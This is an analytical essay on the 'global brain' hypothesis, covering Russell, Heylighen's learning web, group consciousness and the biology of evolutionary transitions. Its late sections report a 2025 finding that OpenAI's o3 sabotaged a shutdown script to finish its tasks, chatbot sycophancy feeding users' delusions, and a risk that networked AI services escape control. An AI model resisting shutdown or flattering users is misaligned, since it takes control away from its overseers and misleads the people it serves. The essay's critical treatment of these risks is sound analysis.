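Lovelock was cautious about calling the Earth alive. He compared the atmosphere to a beehive, which living things build but which is not itself alive. Russell went further. He drew on the work of James Grier Miller, an American systems theorist who had listed the functions that every living system performs. According to *The Global Brain*, a chapter-by-chapter summary by the charity Peace Child International, Russell's version of the list has 19 functions. Eight process matter and energy, nine process information, and two hold the system together. Counterparts in society are easy to find. A table from Principia Cybernetica, adapted from Miller's list, pairs the skin with walls and the immune system with the army and police.

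The test is easy to pass because Miller meant his list to fit living systems of every size. Vidal notes that researchers have applied it to everything from cells and organs to supranational bodies. If a company passes as readily as a planet, passing cannot show that the planet is an organism in any stronger sense than the company is. Miller's list also includes reproduction, and the Earth has no offspring.

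### People as nerve cells

Russell then asked what humanity, a very recent arrival, contributes to Gaia. People differ from other species most clearly in how they communicate and process information, so he concluded that humanity could be the planet's nervous system. *Towards a Global Brain* traces this development back to language, which let people learn from experiences they had not had themselves. Russell considered this perhaps as great a step as sexual reproduction, which let cells pool their hereditary information. Writing, printing, the telegraph and computer networks then carried experience further and faster. In the United States, industrial employment had once doubled about every 16 years, while information employment was doubling in perhaps as little as six.

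Russell also saw a parallel with the growth of a brain before birth. About eight weeks after conception, nerve cells begin to multiply by many millions an hour. Some five weeks later this slows, and the cells start to connect with one another. Similarly, he argued, the human population multiplied for centuries, and its growth is now slowing while telecommunications link people. In later editions, he compared the early internet, which only moved data between machines, to a reflex that connects a sensor to a muscle. He compared the web, where one page leads to a related page, to associative memory, and he expected software to make it a system that can "learn and think for itself".

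The parallel is only rough. Population growth is slowing because people are having fewer children, for reasons such as schooling and contraception that have no counterpart in an embryo. The number of connections in a brain also does not keep increasing, since children lose a large share of them as they grow up.

Russell took the larger story from Teilhard, whom he discovered after he had begun to form his own vision. Teilhard believed consciousness increases with complexity. He placed humanity's spiritual union, which he called the "Omega Point", thousands of years in the future, though he thought radio, television and computers were bringing it closer. Russell thought computer networks could bring it very soon. He also added Gaia, as a body for Teilhard's layer of thought, and meditation, as a practical method.

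Recent writers have added AI to this picture. In *The God Test* (reviewed in Undark, 2026), Robert Wright argues that the neurons of something like a global brain will increasingly be AIs as well as human brains. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, contends that AI systems will link users, cloud platforms and connected devices into networks that develop goals and behave like agents. Schneider's claim is easier to test than Russell's because people can observe how the networks behave without settling whether anything is conscious.

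### Breakthrough or planetary cancer

Russell did not think that connecting people would be enough. He saw humanity wavering between becoming a superorganism and breaking down into chaos, and he thought synergy made the difference. In *Synergy*, he defines this as parts working towards their own goals in ways that spontaneously support one another and the whole. A skin cell in a finger takes in food, gets rid of waste and eventually dies regardless of what the cells in the toes are doing, yet the body benefits. Human society has comparatively little synergy. At the first rumour of a fuel shortage, drivers rush to fill their tanks, which makes the shortage worse.

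Russell blamed this on the way people see themselves. If they believe they end at their own skin, they will put themselves first, and neither argument nor coercion will change that. They need to experience their unity with everything else, which he thought they could do through meditation and other spiritual practices. Without this change, humanity would go on growing at Earth's expense, as a "planetary cancer".

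A driver who fills up early gains whatever the other drivers do, while one who holds back may run out of fuel if the others fill up. A change of heart in only some people would therefore leave them vulnerable to the rest. This is the problem of the free rider, who takes the benefits of cooperation without making the sacrifices it requires. The writer Howard Bloom reports in *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain* that, because of this problem, many evolutionary biologists would scorn the assumptions behind Russell's vision.

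Russell's answer was that a minority might be enough. According to PCI, he cited the Maharishi's claim that an age of enlightenment would begin if 1% of humanity meditated, along with reports that crime falls in cities where 1% of people do so. He also cited the "hundredth monkey", a story in which a new habit jumped from one group of Japanese monkeys to others once enough animals had learned it. Much of the research on meditation and crime came from the Transcendental Meditation movement. The primatologists who had watched the monkeys reported instead that the habit spread over years as the animals learned from one another. Unless minds can influence each other directly, Russell has no mechanism by which a meditating minority would change everyone else.

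Russell's higher level is therefore much more one of consciousness than of control. Control in Turchin's sense requires something that represents the state of humanity and limits what people do on that basis. Russell's account includes nothing like this, and synergy in his sense involves no "coercion or restraint". The closest it comes to a controller is the changed self-image that would make a person hold back at the petrol station, but each person would have their own, and it would not be a level above them.

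### The ten-billion argument

Russell also used numbers to argue that the leap might be close. A living cell contains about ten billion atoms, and the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that he associated with thought, contains about ten billion cells. In both cases, something new appeared when roughly that many parts were organised and connected. The world's population might level off at about ten billion, so a new level of consciousness might appear then. Russell thought it could also happen at eight billion people or at eleven.

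| Parts and whole | Russell's figure | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in a cell | 10^10 | About 4 × 10^10 in the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 10^14 in a typical human cell |
| Cells in a brain | 10^10 in the cortex | About 1.6 × 10^10 neurons in the cortex, and 8.6 × 10^10 in the whole brain |
| People on Earth | 10^10, expected | About 8.3 × 10^9 in 2026 |

The *E. coli* figure comes from P2P Foundation's *Ten Billion Treshold for Evolutionary Leaps in Cooperation Capacity*, a later restatement of the argument. The neuron counts come from a 2009 study by the neuroscientist Frederico Azevedo and colleagues. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

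Heylighen called the argument "not more than a coarse analogy" and objected that the brain has 100 billion neurons, not ten billion. He is roughly right about the whole brain, but Russell was counting only the cortex, and his figure is within a factor of two of the modern count.

Counting only the neurons in the cortex makes Russell's number roughly right but undermines the idea that the number matters. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has about 69 billion connected neurons, far more than the cortex. People born without a cerebellum are conscious, so those neurons contribute little or nothing to consciousness. Comparisons between species also weaken the idea. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as people. Macaques have fewer than two billion, and few scientists doubt that they are conscious.

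The first row of the table has a similar problem, because 10^10 atoms fits a bacterium, whereas the cells that Russell counts in the second row contain thousands of times more. The series also leaves out the step from single cells to multicellular bodies, which is the standard example of a new level. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, but the roundworm *C. elegans*, a complete animal with muscles, a gut and a nervous system, has only about a thousand. P2P Foundation counts bacterial colonies in favour of the ten-billion threshold because they can contain hundreds of billions of connected cells, but such colonies show no sign of a mind.

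There are so many things to count that almost any result can be made to fit. Williams accepted that an adult brain has about 90 billion neurons, calculated that a six-month-old baby has nine billion, and concluded that the planet's consciousness is still in its infancy. His calculation assumes that neurons make up the same share of a baby's cells as of an adult's. Russell contradicts this in his own chapter on the brain, where he writes that a fetus already has most of the nerve cells it will ever have.

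### A phase transition without a critical point

The German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress tried to strengthen the argument. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) treated computers as active members of the network, not just as a means for people to communicate. Besides a large number of units, they required the units to be "tightly but flexibly coupled", with enough connections per unit, connections of the right kind, and enough activity. Heylighen describes the result as a phase transition, a sudden change in the organisation of a whole system, as when water freezes.

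In physics, the number of parts does not trigger such a change. A glass of water and a lake freeze at the same temperature, because freezing depends on whether the attraction between molecules overcomes their motion. In a network whose links form at random, one cluster containing a sizeable share of all the nodes appears once the average node has more than one link, whether the network has a million nodes or ten billion. In both cases, a theory explains what changes and at what value. Mayer-Kress and Barczys gave no values for their conditions, so nobody could say in advance when the global brain would appear. If every connected device counts as a unit, the internet has had more than ten billion units for years.

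They did make some more specific comparisons between the brain and the network. Any two neurons in the cortex are at most three to five connections apart, and they estimated that five to ten phone calls could link any two people. Data took 70 milliseconds to travel from Illinois to California and back, and 500 for the round trip to Japan. They expected worldwide delays to fall towards about 150 milliseconds, the limit set by the speed of light. They also predicted that the network would have brief periods of synchronous activity, as the brain does. Groups of neurons that respond to different features of an object oscillate together for about a tenth of a second, which may be how the brain combines the features into one perception.

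Researchers could look for synchrony in internet traffic, but finding it would prove little, because traffic already rises and falls in step when millions of people watch the same football match. Synchrony would be evidence of a brain only if it served some function, such as combining information that no single user or machine had put together.

### Could a society be conscious?

Spencer's comparison of society with an organism failed for consciousness, which in a society is spread over all the members. He thought that no part of society can specialise in feeling, as an animal's nervous system does, because the members are physically separate. He concluded that a society exists for the good of its members, not the other way round.

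Telecommunications have not changed this, since a person with a telephone feels as much as a person without one. But Spencer's observation shows only that the members are conscious, which does not rule out that the whole is conscious too.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that materialists, who believe that everything including the mind is physical, should take that possibility seriously. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that they should also accept consciousness in aliens that behave much as we do but have very different bodies, because refusing would be prejudice in favour of Earth. Some of these aliens might have brains in several separate pieces that exchange signals, or heads full of millions of cooperating insects. Once materialists accept such cases,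 they can no longer deny that something is conscious because it is spread out in space or made of smaller animals. Low intelligence is not a reason either, since they already accept that rabbits are conscious.

If materialism is true, the United States looks like a candidate for consciousness. It takes in information about its surroundings, responds to threats, and reports on and criticizes its own condition. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, leaves readers free to accept this conclusion, give up materialism, find a good reason why materialism does not imply it, or distrust this style of metaphysics altogether.

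The French philosopher François Kammerer tried to find such a reason in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). He proposed, roughly, that a group is not conscious if it functions as it does only because its members have thoughts about the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude every real group. He also found it unintuitive that a group's consciousness would depend on details inside its members' heads.

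Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more general reason. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts affect one another beyond what they would if the system were cut at its weakest point. When systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. In 2015, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch applied this rule to two people in conversation and to the population of the United States. Each brain is far more integrated than the group, so under this rule only the individual people are conscious. The theory also implies that ordinary digital computers are not conscious, whatever they do, so adding AI programs to the network would not make it conscious.

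Under this rule, if people became so closely connected that the group was more integrated than any one brain, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. This might apply to Turchin's directly connected nervous systems. It would also rule out what Russell hoped for, because he expected people to take part knowingly in the larger awareness.

More than a hundred researchers signed a 2023 letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and a large experiment in 2025 failed to find the sustained synchrony in the back of the cortex that the theory predicts. Nobody can calculate integrated information for a whole brain, let alone a society.

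Most of the evidence that Russell's supporters offered for a shared mind would not prove that one exists, even if it were sound. In her foreword to a later edition of Russell's book, the writer Marilyn Ferguson mentions women in the same dormitory whose menstrual cycles become synchronised. A 2006 study of 186 Chinese women found no such effect. Even if it had, a smell could have been the cause, and the synchrony would not show that the women shared a mind.

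Better evidence would have to come from a measure of consciousness that works in people. Doctors can stimulate a patient's cortex with a magnetic pulse and record how complex the response is, which distinguishes waking from dreamless sleep and anaesthesia fairly reliably. But researchers calibrated this test on people who could say whether they had been conscious. A society's statements cannot be used this way, because an official or spokesperson wrote each one, and that person's knowledge and motives explain the words. A report of collective experience from the network would be more interesting if no member, human or machine, had composed it or learned to imitate such reports.

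## Heylighen's global brain: an intelligent network with no one in charge

Heylighen objected that Russell and Mayer-Kress never explained how or why a new level of organisation would emerge. He and his colleagues in Brussels wanted mechanisms that people could program and test. The World Wide Web gave them their opportunity in the early 1990s. Heylighen, like Russell, compared its links to associations in a memory. He concluded that the web might become the brain of Turchin's super-being, as he told the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021).

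Heylighen's 2011 review describes the global brain as a network of people, computers and stored knowledge that makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers ideas. Nobody is in charge of it, because its knowledge and intelligence come from the interactions of all its parts. The network obviously exists, but it is much less obvious that it makes any decisions beyond those of the people and organisations in it. Heylighen has to show how it could, using the mechanisms he proposes.

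Heylighen draws on three older traditions. Organicists such as Spencer saw factories as society's digestive system and roads as its arteries. Heylighen thinks they overlooked conflict, and that this made the comparison useful to people in power. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, calmed the plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs. Encyclopedists wanted to bring all human knowledge together. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, imagined people in armchairs calling up any passage they wanted on a screen, and H. G. Wells hoped that a permanent world encyclopaedia would lead to peace. Heylighen thinks they relied too much on planning, because knowledge changes too fast and depends too much on context for anyone to organise centrally. Emergentists such as Teilhard and Russell expected closer communication to produce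 a higher consciousness, an expectation Heylighen considers wishful thinking.

Heylighen added two fields to these traditions: evolutionary theory, which raises the question of why selfish individuals would cooperate, and cybernetics, with its levels of control. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt complains that Heylighen still thinks too much in terms of organisms. Ronfeldt would rather study forms of organisation than look for society's organs. But Heylighen's mechanisms could work whether or not society resembles a body.

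### Traces that prompt further work

In stigmergy, a trace that one agent leaves in a shared medium prompts another agent to act. Termites build their mounds this way, although no termite has a plan for the mound. A termite drops a bit of scented mud, and the scent attracts other termites, which add their own mud where the most has already piled up.

Wikipedia is Heylighen's main human example. A few dozen people from different countries may work on a typical article over several years, generally without meeting or writing to each other. Each responds to the text the others left. The site keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad deletion. Repeated editing tends to preserve clear and accurate passages and remove poor ones. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen treats this as a case of variation and selection.

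He also describes how a medium can come to guide the agents that use it. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, others follow because walking is easier there, and their steps widen the path. Once a network of paths exists, each animal changes it very little but follows it nearly everywhere. Heylighen then calls the medium a mediator, because it coordinates what the animals do. He expected the internet to develop in the same way and eventually control people's interactions, though this leaves open what the controller would be.

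Wikipedia shows that strangers can produce an enormous encyclopedia without a central plan. It is weaker evidence that they can do so with no one in charge, since volunteer administrators lock disputed pages and block vandals. Whether stigmergy helps or harms a group depends on which traces the medium strengthens. Army ants that lose contact with their colony sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die of exhaustion, although each ant is responding to the trail as it normally would.

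### A web that learns from its users

Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed rules for strengthening the right links on the web. They borrowed from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active at nearly the same time. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) gave every link a weight and changed the weights each time somebody followed a link.

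Suppose readers go from a page called Dog to a page called Cat, and then to Mouse, and that all the links between these pages start with a strength of zero.

| Rule | Effect of one trip | Weight after five trips |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: strengthen the links that the reader followed | Dog→Cat and Cat→Mouse gain 1 | 5 each |
| Transitivity: strengthen the shortcut | Dog→Mouse gains 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Symmetry: strengthen the way back | Cat→Dog and Mouse→Cat gain 0.3 | 1.5 each |

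Each page displays only its ten strongest links. If the tenth link on the Dog page has a weight of 2, the shortcut to Mouse replaces it, although nobody has chosen that shortcut. If three later readers take it, its weight rises to 5.5 and it overtakes the link to Cat. If nobody takes it, other links will soon push it off the list. Transitivity and symmetry add new links, and readers' choices determine which ones stay.

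Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a small network of the 150 most frequent English nouns, with more than 22,000 possible links. They ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time, according to Principia Cybernetica. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry. All links began with small random weights. Volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists started at a random word and picked the most closely associated word from a list of ten, or asked for ten more. Their choice took them to that word's page, where they chose again. Bollen and Heylighen later estimated in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* that about 600 people took part in each run. They based this on some 12,000 requests at about ten choices per visit, and assumed that most people took part only once.

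The lists quickly began to make sense. In the second run, the links from "mind" originally led to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After participants had made 600 choices across the network, "thought", "idea" and "research" were at the top, though "light" and "law" were still on the list. After 4,200 choices, the list began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". Words also formed groups that nobody had programmed, such as "day", "evening" and "week", or "authority", "power" and "influence". At least six of the twenty strongest links had gained weight from transitivity or symmetry before participants began choosing them regularly.

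The method also favored links that got ahead early, because people tend to click on what they see first. Especially in the first run, almost all paths ended up in one cluster of popular words, and the network learned little about the words outside it. Symmetry reduced this effect by creating links that led back out of the cluster. The link strengths in the two final networks had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Since the runs differed in their rules, participants and random starting weights, we can't tell how much of the difference between the networks was due to chance.

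To check whether the rules recover what users have in mind, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the volunteers with a program whose associations they knew. The program trained 20 networks, whose average correlation was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the program's associations. They had taken those associations from the networks in the earlier experiments, which looks circular, but they replied that any well-structured set would have worked. The reply is reasonable, because the simulation only tested whether the rules could copy a known set. Bollen and Heylighen did not test whether the reorganised network achieved the project's purpose of helping people find things faster.

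The experiments are also limited as evidence for a global brain because, in this task, the network averaged knowledge that its users already had in common. Nearly every participant knew, for example, that "mind" goes with "thought". An intelligent network would have to solve problems that none of its users could solve alone.

Extending the method to the whole web was difficult. Authors write links into the text of their pages, so other people cannot easily change them, and servers would have had to share data on where each reader had come from. A click also does not show that the page was any good. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later version that would take into account how interesting users found each page. By 2007, nobody had applied the algorithm to the whole web, but Heylighen saw a similar process in Google's PageRank, which ranks a page by the links that lead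 to it directly or indirectly. PageRank draws on the choices of millions of people, but Google decides how to count them, just as Bollen and Heylighen had set the values of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 themselves.

Some critics feared that rewarding popular links would favour conventional wisdom. Bollen and Heylighen replied that specialists would be the main visitors to specialised pages and would strengthen the links they need. This works if the audiences stay separate, but in their first experiment most readers ended up at the same few words.

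### Falling friction

Heylighen also expected technology to bring the parts of the global brain closer together. He argues that competition drives what the American designer Buckminster Fuller called "ephemeralization", or doing more with less, because those who get more from the same effort tend to win, and the others have to copy them or disappear. Goods and information then travel with less and less waste, which he compares to a fall in friction. If you hit the first in a row of hard billiard balls, a dozen may start to move, but in a row of soft clay balls the movement stops almost at once. As friction falls in a society, one person's action affects more people further away.

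His most dramatic figures concern communication. A courier on horseback who took a month to deliver a 10,000-byte letter carried about 0.03 bits a second. The telegraph reached about 3 bits a second, and optical fibres carry billions, so the rate increased about 100-billion-fold in 200 years. This exaggerates the change, because it compares a single letter with the full capacity of a cable. A courier with a thousand letters would have carried about 30 bits a second, ten times as much as the telegraph. But a telegram could arrive the same day, and speed often matters more than length to people who have to coordinate.

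When actions reach further, people also get in each other's way more often. Heylighen calls this social friction, and his example is two cars that block each other at a narrow crossing until a priority rule lets both through. He argues that evolution will produce rules and institutions that reduce social friction, just as it reduces waste. However, a company that saves fuel keeps the savings, while a person who obeys a rule may make a sacrifice that mainly benefits others. Competition is therefore a much better reason to expect cheap communication than to expect good institutions. Heylighen extrapolated the general acceleration to a transition around 2040, but he admitted that the internet was so far efficient mainly in the physical and informational sense. It had grown too fast for institutions to keep up, which led to information overload and cybercrime.

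### Free riders, conformists and warlords

Heylighen says other global brain researchers had not tackled the problem of free riders. He thinks the web largely avoids it for knowledge, because someone who shares a recipe still has it, and someone who writes a useful blog may gain a reputation. But a worldwide system would also have to manage things that people use up, such as fish. Heylighen argues more generally that people do not compete with the medium they share, so the two can develop a relationship that benefits both. He adds that unsustainable relationships will eventually end, but overfishing can end because there are no fish left.

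In 1995, Heylighen and the American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that a shared culture can restrain free riders through conformist pressure. In a group whose members communicate closely or imitate each other, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority. A free rider is usually alone and so faces strong pressure to follow the rules. Groups whose rules best promote cooperation then outcompete other groups, and as communication spreads, cooperation extends to larger and larger groups.

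Conformity strengthens whatever most people already do. Suppose each newcomer watches three members chosen at random and does what most of them do. If 10% of the members cheat, the chance that a newcomer sees at least two cheats is just under 3%, so cheating dies out. If 60% cheat, the chance is about 65%, so cheating spreads. Conformity also cannot work against cheating that nobody sees. The internet may weaken it further, since the only cheat in a village can find thousands of like-minded people online.

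The argument therefore depends on competition between groups to favour the cooperative ones. This could explain how tribes or companies became more cooperative, but a group that included all of humanity would have no other group to compete with.

Wilson argues, against Heylighen, that when the parts of a system each adapt for their own benefit, the whole will not work well unless something selects the parts for their effect on the whole. Some primate societies, for example, are stable, but their strongest members bully all the others. Heylighen replies that the effect of a local change on the whole is usually very hard to know. He relies instead on neighbours adjusting to each other until the adjustments have spread through the system, as when a shortage raises prices and suppliers produce more. He adds that science already works this way across the world. A system can also replace a failed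 arrangement without dying, as Belgium does when it elects a different government.

The Belgian example supports Wilson at least as much, because voters can judge how the whole country is doing. By the end of the conversation, Heylighen agreed that bottom-up adjustment often needs help from above, provided that governments experiment with their policies. Nobody would be in charge of such a global brain as a whole, but a government would have far more influence over it than an ordinary user.

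In 2000, the Australian evolutionist John Stewart proposed a mechanism that allows for someone in charge. As Heylighen reports it, a warlord may seize a community just to exploit it. But rival warlords will push him aside if his community is weak, so he has to make it thrive by protecting it from attack and creating institutions that suppress internal conflict and free riding. The exploiter thus becomes a manager, and Stewart thought the same could happen to any institution or shared culture that gained control over a group.

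Whether this benefits the warlord depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he can seize goods worth 100 at once and ruin the community, or take 30 a year and leave it productive. After four years, the patient ruler has 120. A ruler who expects to fall after three years would get only 90, so he does better to plunder. Rivals have to be strong enough to make him govern well, but not so strong that he stops planning ahead. Even a patient ruler has reason to stop only the abuses that leave him worse off, which do not include his own.

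Stewart's mechanism also requires the warlord to need his people. Rulers who live on oil exports can neglect their subjects and stay rich, and a ruler whose AI systems did most of the work would need them even less. A single world ruler would also have no outside rivals. The mechanism is therefore least reliable for a worldwide controller, which is the case that matters most for the global brain.

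Heylighen wrote that biologists generally agree that transitions to a higher level are rare and difficult, because cooperators need sophisticated protection against free riders. He conceded that humanity is not yet a superorganism, because people also waver between solidarity and selfishness. His later definition, quoted on organism.earth, describes the idea that people have become so interdependent that they already form a superorganism. But interdependence is a lower standard than integration, since countries can depend heavily on each other's trade and still go to war.

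Cadell Last, another member of the circle, described the obstacle in political terms. In *Information-energy metasystem model*, Last (2015) identifies three stable forms of human organisation so far: tribes, kingdoms and nation-states. He considers present control systems inadequate for a global society and thinks the internet and renewable energy could support a fourth form, if people are able and willing to redesign their institutions.

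### Why a network and not a single machine

In *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Heylighen (2012) rejects Good's idea of a machine that designs ever better versions of itself. He argues that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and actions, so a closed system cannot produce an intelligence explosion. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

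This is a good argument against a machine that becomes all-knowing by thought alone. It applies much less to today's AI systems, which learn from text people wrote, search the web, run programs and operate other software. These systems are part of the network, as Heylighen expected, but the company that trains a system decides much of how it behaves. An intelligence can therefore draw on the whole network while a single company controls it.

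In *Return to Eden?* (2013), Heylighen extrapolates present trends and predicts that within a few decades the distributed global brain will have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He also warns of cascading failures in a highly connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, passive lives in which people lose their abilities, and a conservative backlash against rapid change. He suggests a "global immune system" as a precaution.

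The first three attributes extend what computer networks already do. The fourth, benevolence, is a goal, and a network does not acquire it by becoming more capable. A network that can deliver anything at almost no cost can deliver propaganda as cheaply as medical advice. Heylighen can show that the network would be benevolent only if his solution to the free-rider problem works on a global scale.

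The economist Glen Weyl goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which Weyl compared superintelligence to Lovelock's Gaia and warned that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. His sense of the word differs from Bostrom's, and if superintelligence in his sense already exists, we can't infer from that what will change when AI becomes more capable.

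The American mathematician Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, gave AI a much more central role. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* summarises his "WorldWideBrain" as an intelligence that emerges from a worldwide community of intelligent software agents. In Heylighen's learning web, the links adapt to how people browse, while in Goertzel's version the programs themselves do much of the thinking. His version therefore depends less on people's willingness to cooperate, but he has to explain what goals the programs would have. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) discusses one approach, the "open-ended intelligence" of the Brussels researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, as an alternative to an AI that maximises a fixed reward.

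### Language models without goals of their own

Heylighen has since addressed the same question for language models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), where he argues that values come from the struggle to stay alive. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, and natural selection has given it internal signals that help it avoid fatal mistakes. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Competition for resources also gave animals a drive to dominate others.

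A language model has no such history. It produces answers for people, gets its goals from their prompts, and simply stops if the power fails. Developers and users select models for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes the models submissive. He therefore sees no reason to fear that they will want to enslave or exterminate humanity. He does worry about sycophancy, because a chatbot that always agrees can strengthen a user's delusions, and he cites cases of psychosis and suicide. This concern resembles his earlier warning about people losing touch with reality. It also involves the same kind of feedback as the learning web, since both systems learn to provide more of what users choose.

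He also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Anyone acting in the real world faces more facts and possible consequences than a computer could ever evaluate. Because of this difficulty, known as the frame problem, an intelligent system needs values to determine what is relevant. Heylighen argues that language models can focus on what matters because they absorbed human values together with human knowledge. On this view, a machine whose only value was making paperclips could not work out how to turn the world into them.

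But a system does not have to evaluate everything to be effective. A chess program cannot examine every possible game, yet it beats the best human players by searching a small fraction of them and estimating the rest. Someone can also know what people value without sharing their values, as swindlers do.

His argument about goals has a similar gap. Heylighen accepts that an AI system can form subgoals to achieve the goal its user gave it, and staying switched on may be one of them. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. Since the model could not finish the problems if it was off, it could have done this without an instinct for survival.

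Heylighen's case also concerns individual models more than the network they belong to. Schneider calls the risk that AI services from different companies link up without a designer and escape ordinary alignment methods the "megasystem control problem". If stigmergy works as Heylighen says, simple agents can produce coordinated behaviour that none of them intends, so the network could be harmful even if no model in it has goals.

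## Evolutionary biology: when parts become a new individual, and whether AI could be such a case

Heylighen conceded that biologists regard the step to a higher level as rare and difficult. Turchin identified such a step by looking for something new that controls existing systems, whereas most biologists who study these steps now look for something new that reproduces.

Their account goes back to *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight steps that made life more complex, the last of them human language. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined the steps mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that after many of these steps, things that used to reproduce independently could reproduce only as parts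 of a larger whole. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria but can now multiply only inside a cell.

Some steps meet only one of these criteria. When DNA replaced RNA as the hereditary material, the way information was stored changed, but no separate organisms merged. Critics said the list lacked unity, and much of the later research has focused on transitions in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.

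In 2015, the biologist Stuart West and colleagues described such a transition in two steps. Individuals form a cooperative group, and the group then becomes so integrated that it is itself an individual. Its members then divide the work, communicate, cannot do without one another and have almost no conflicts. Most groups never reach the second step. Lionesses hunt together and nurse one another's cubs, but each still has her own cubs.

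### One body from one cell

Almost every animal begins life as a single cell, even if its parents consisted of trillions. This bottleneck explains much of the cooperation between the cells of a body. The British biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the others have as a result, and r is how closely the helper is related to them. Suppose a cell gives up one descendant so that other cells can have three more. In a body that grew from one egg, the cells are genetically almost identical, so r is about 1 and r × b is about 3, which is more than c. If the cells came from many sources and r was 0.25, r × b would be 0.75, which is less than c, and selection would favour cells that did not help.

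Biologists can test this on a social amoeba whose cells live separately until food runs out. Thousands of them then crawl together, and about a fifth die forming a stalk that lifts the others, which become spores. In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues let these amoebas evolve in mixed groups whose cells were not closely related. Mutants that avoided becoming stalk grew more common, and some of them could no longer form a stalk. When each generation started from a single cell, such mutants did not take over.

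The bottleneck also exposes cheating mutations to natural selection. A mutation that makes a cell multiply while harming its neighbours may kill the body, but the cell's descendants normally die with it. If the same mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, and that body will probably do badly.

Cheats occasionally escape the body they arose in. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, cites contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become lineages of their own. But cheats can also help to create a new individual. Rainey and colleagues worked with bacteria that glue themselves together into a floating mat. Mutants that stop making glue eventually sink the mat, but they can also swim away. When the researchers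 used these swimmers to found the next mats, the mats became better at producing new mats, while the individual cells grew less well. Mutants that had once only destroyed mats were now part of the mats' life cycle, and selection began to act on the group.

### How insects police each other

Insect colonies have no such bottleneck, so conflict remains. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains that workers in many species of bees, wasps and ants can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son but only 0.25 to a son of the queen, so she passes on more of her genes by laying eggs herself.

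Whether other workers benefit when a worker lays eggs depends on how many males the queen mated with. If she mated with one, all workers are full sisters, and a worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375, higher than to a son of the queen. But a honeybee queen mates with ten or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. With ten fathers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son falls to 0.15, lower than to a son of the queen. Workers then pass on more of their genes by raising the queen's sons and destroying each other's eggs, and honeybee workers do eat most eggs that other workers lay.

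Conflict can also disappear without policing. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* presents a mathematical model in which a mother at first manipulates her offspring into helping her. Their help lets her specialise in laying eggs, and she eventually lays so many that the offspring do better by helping voluntarily.

Policing fits Turchin's definition of control, because the workers detect a foreign egg and limit what its mother can achieve. The colony has control without a separate controller. Control also often exists without a new individual. Turchin counted an army of conscripts and a computer with a stored program as metasystems, but soldiers have their own children and factories build the computers, so neither is a new individual in the biological sense.

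The biologists' criteria are narrower than Turchin's and easier to check, since we can observe whether the parts still reproduce on their own. But they are little help in judging how much power a system has. An AI system could run most of an economy without reproducing, so failing the biologists' test is no reason to think it harmless.

### Where human societies stand

Language was the last step on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list and the one critics most often reject. It changed how people pass on information, but people still have children as individuals and couples, not as parts of a society that reproduces.

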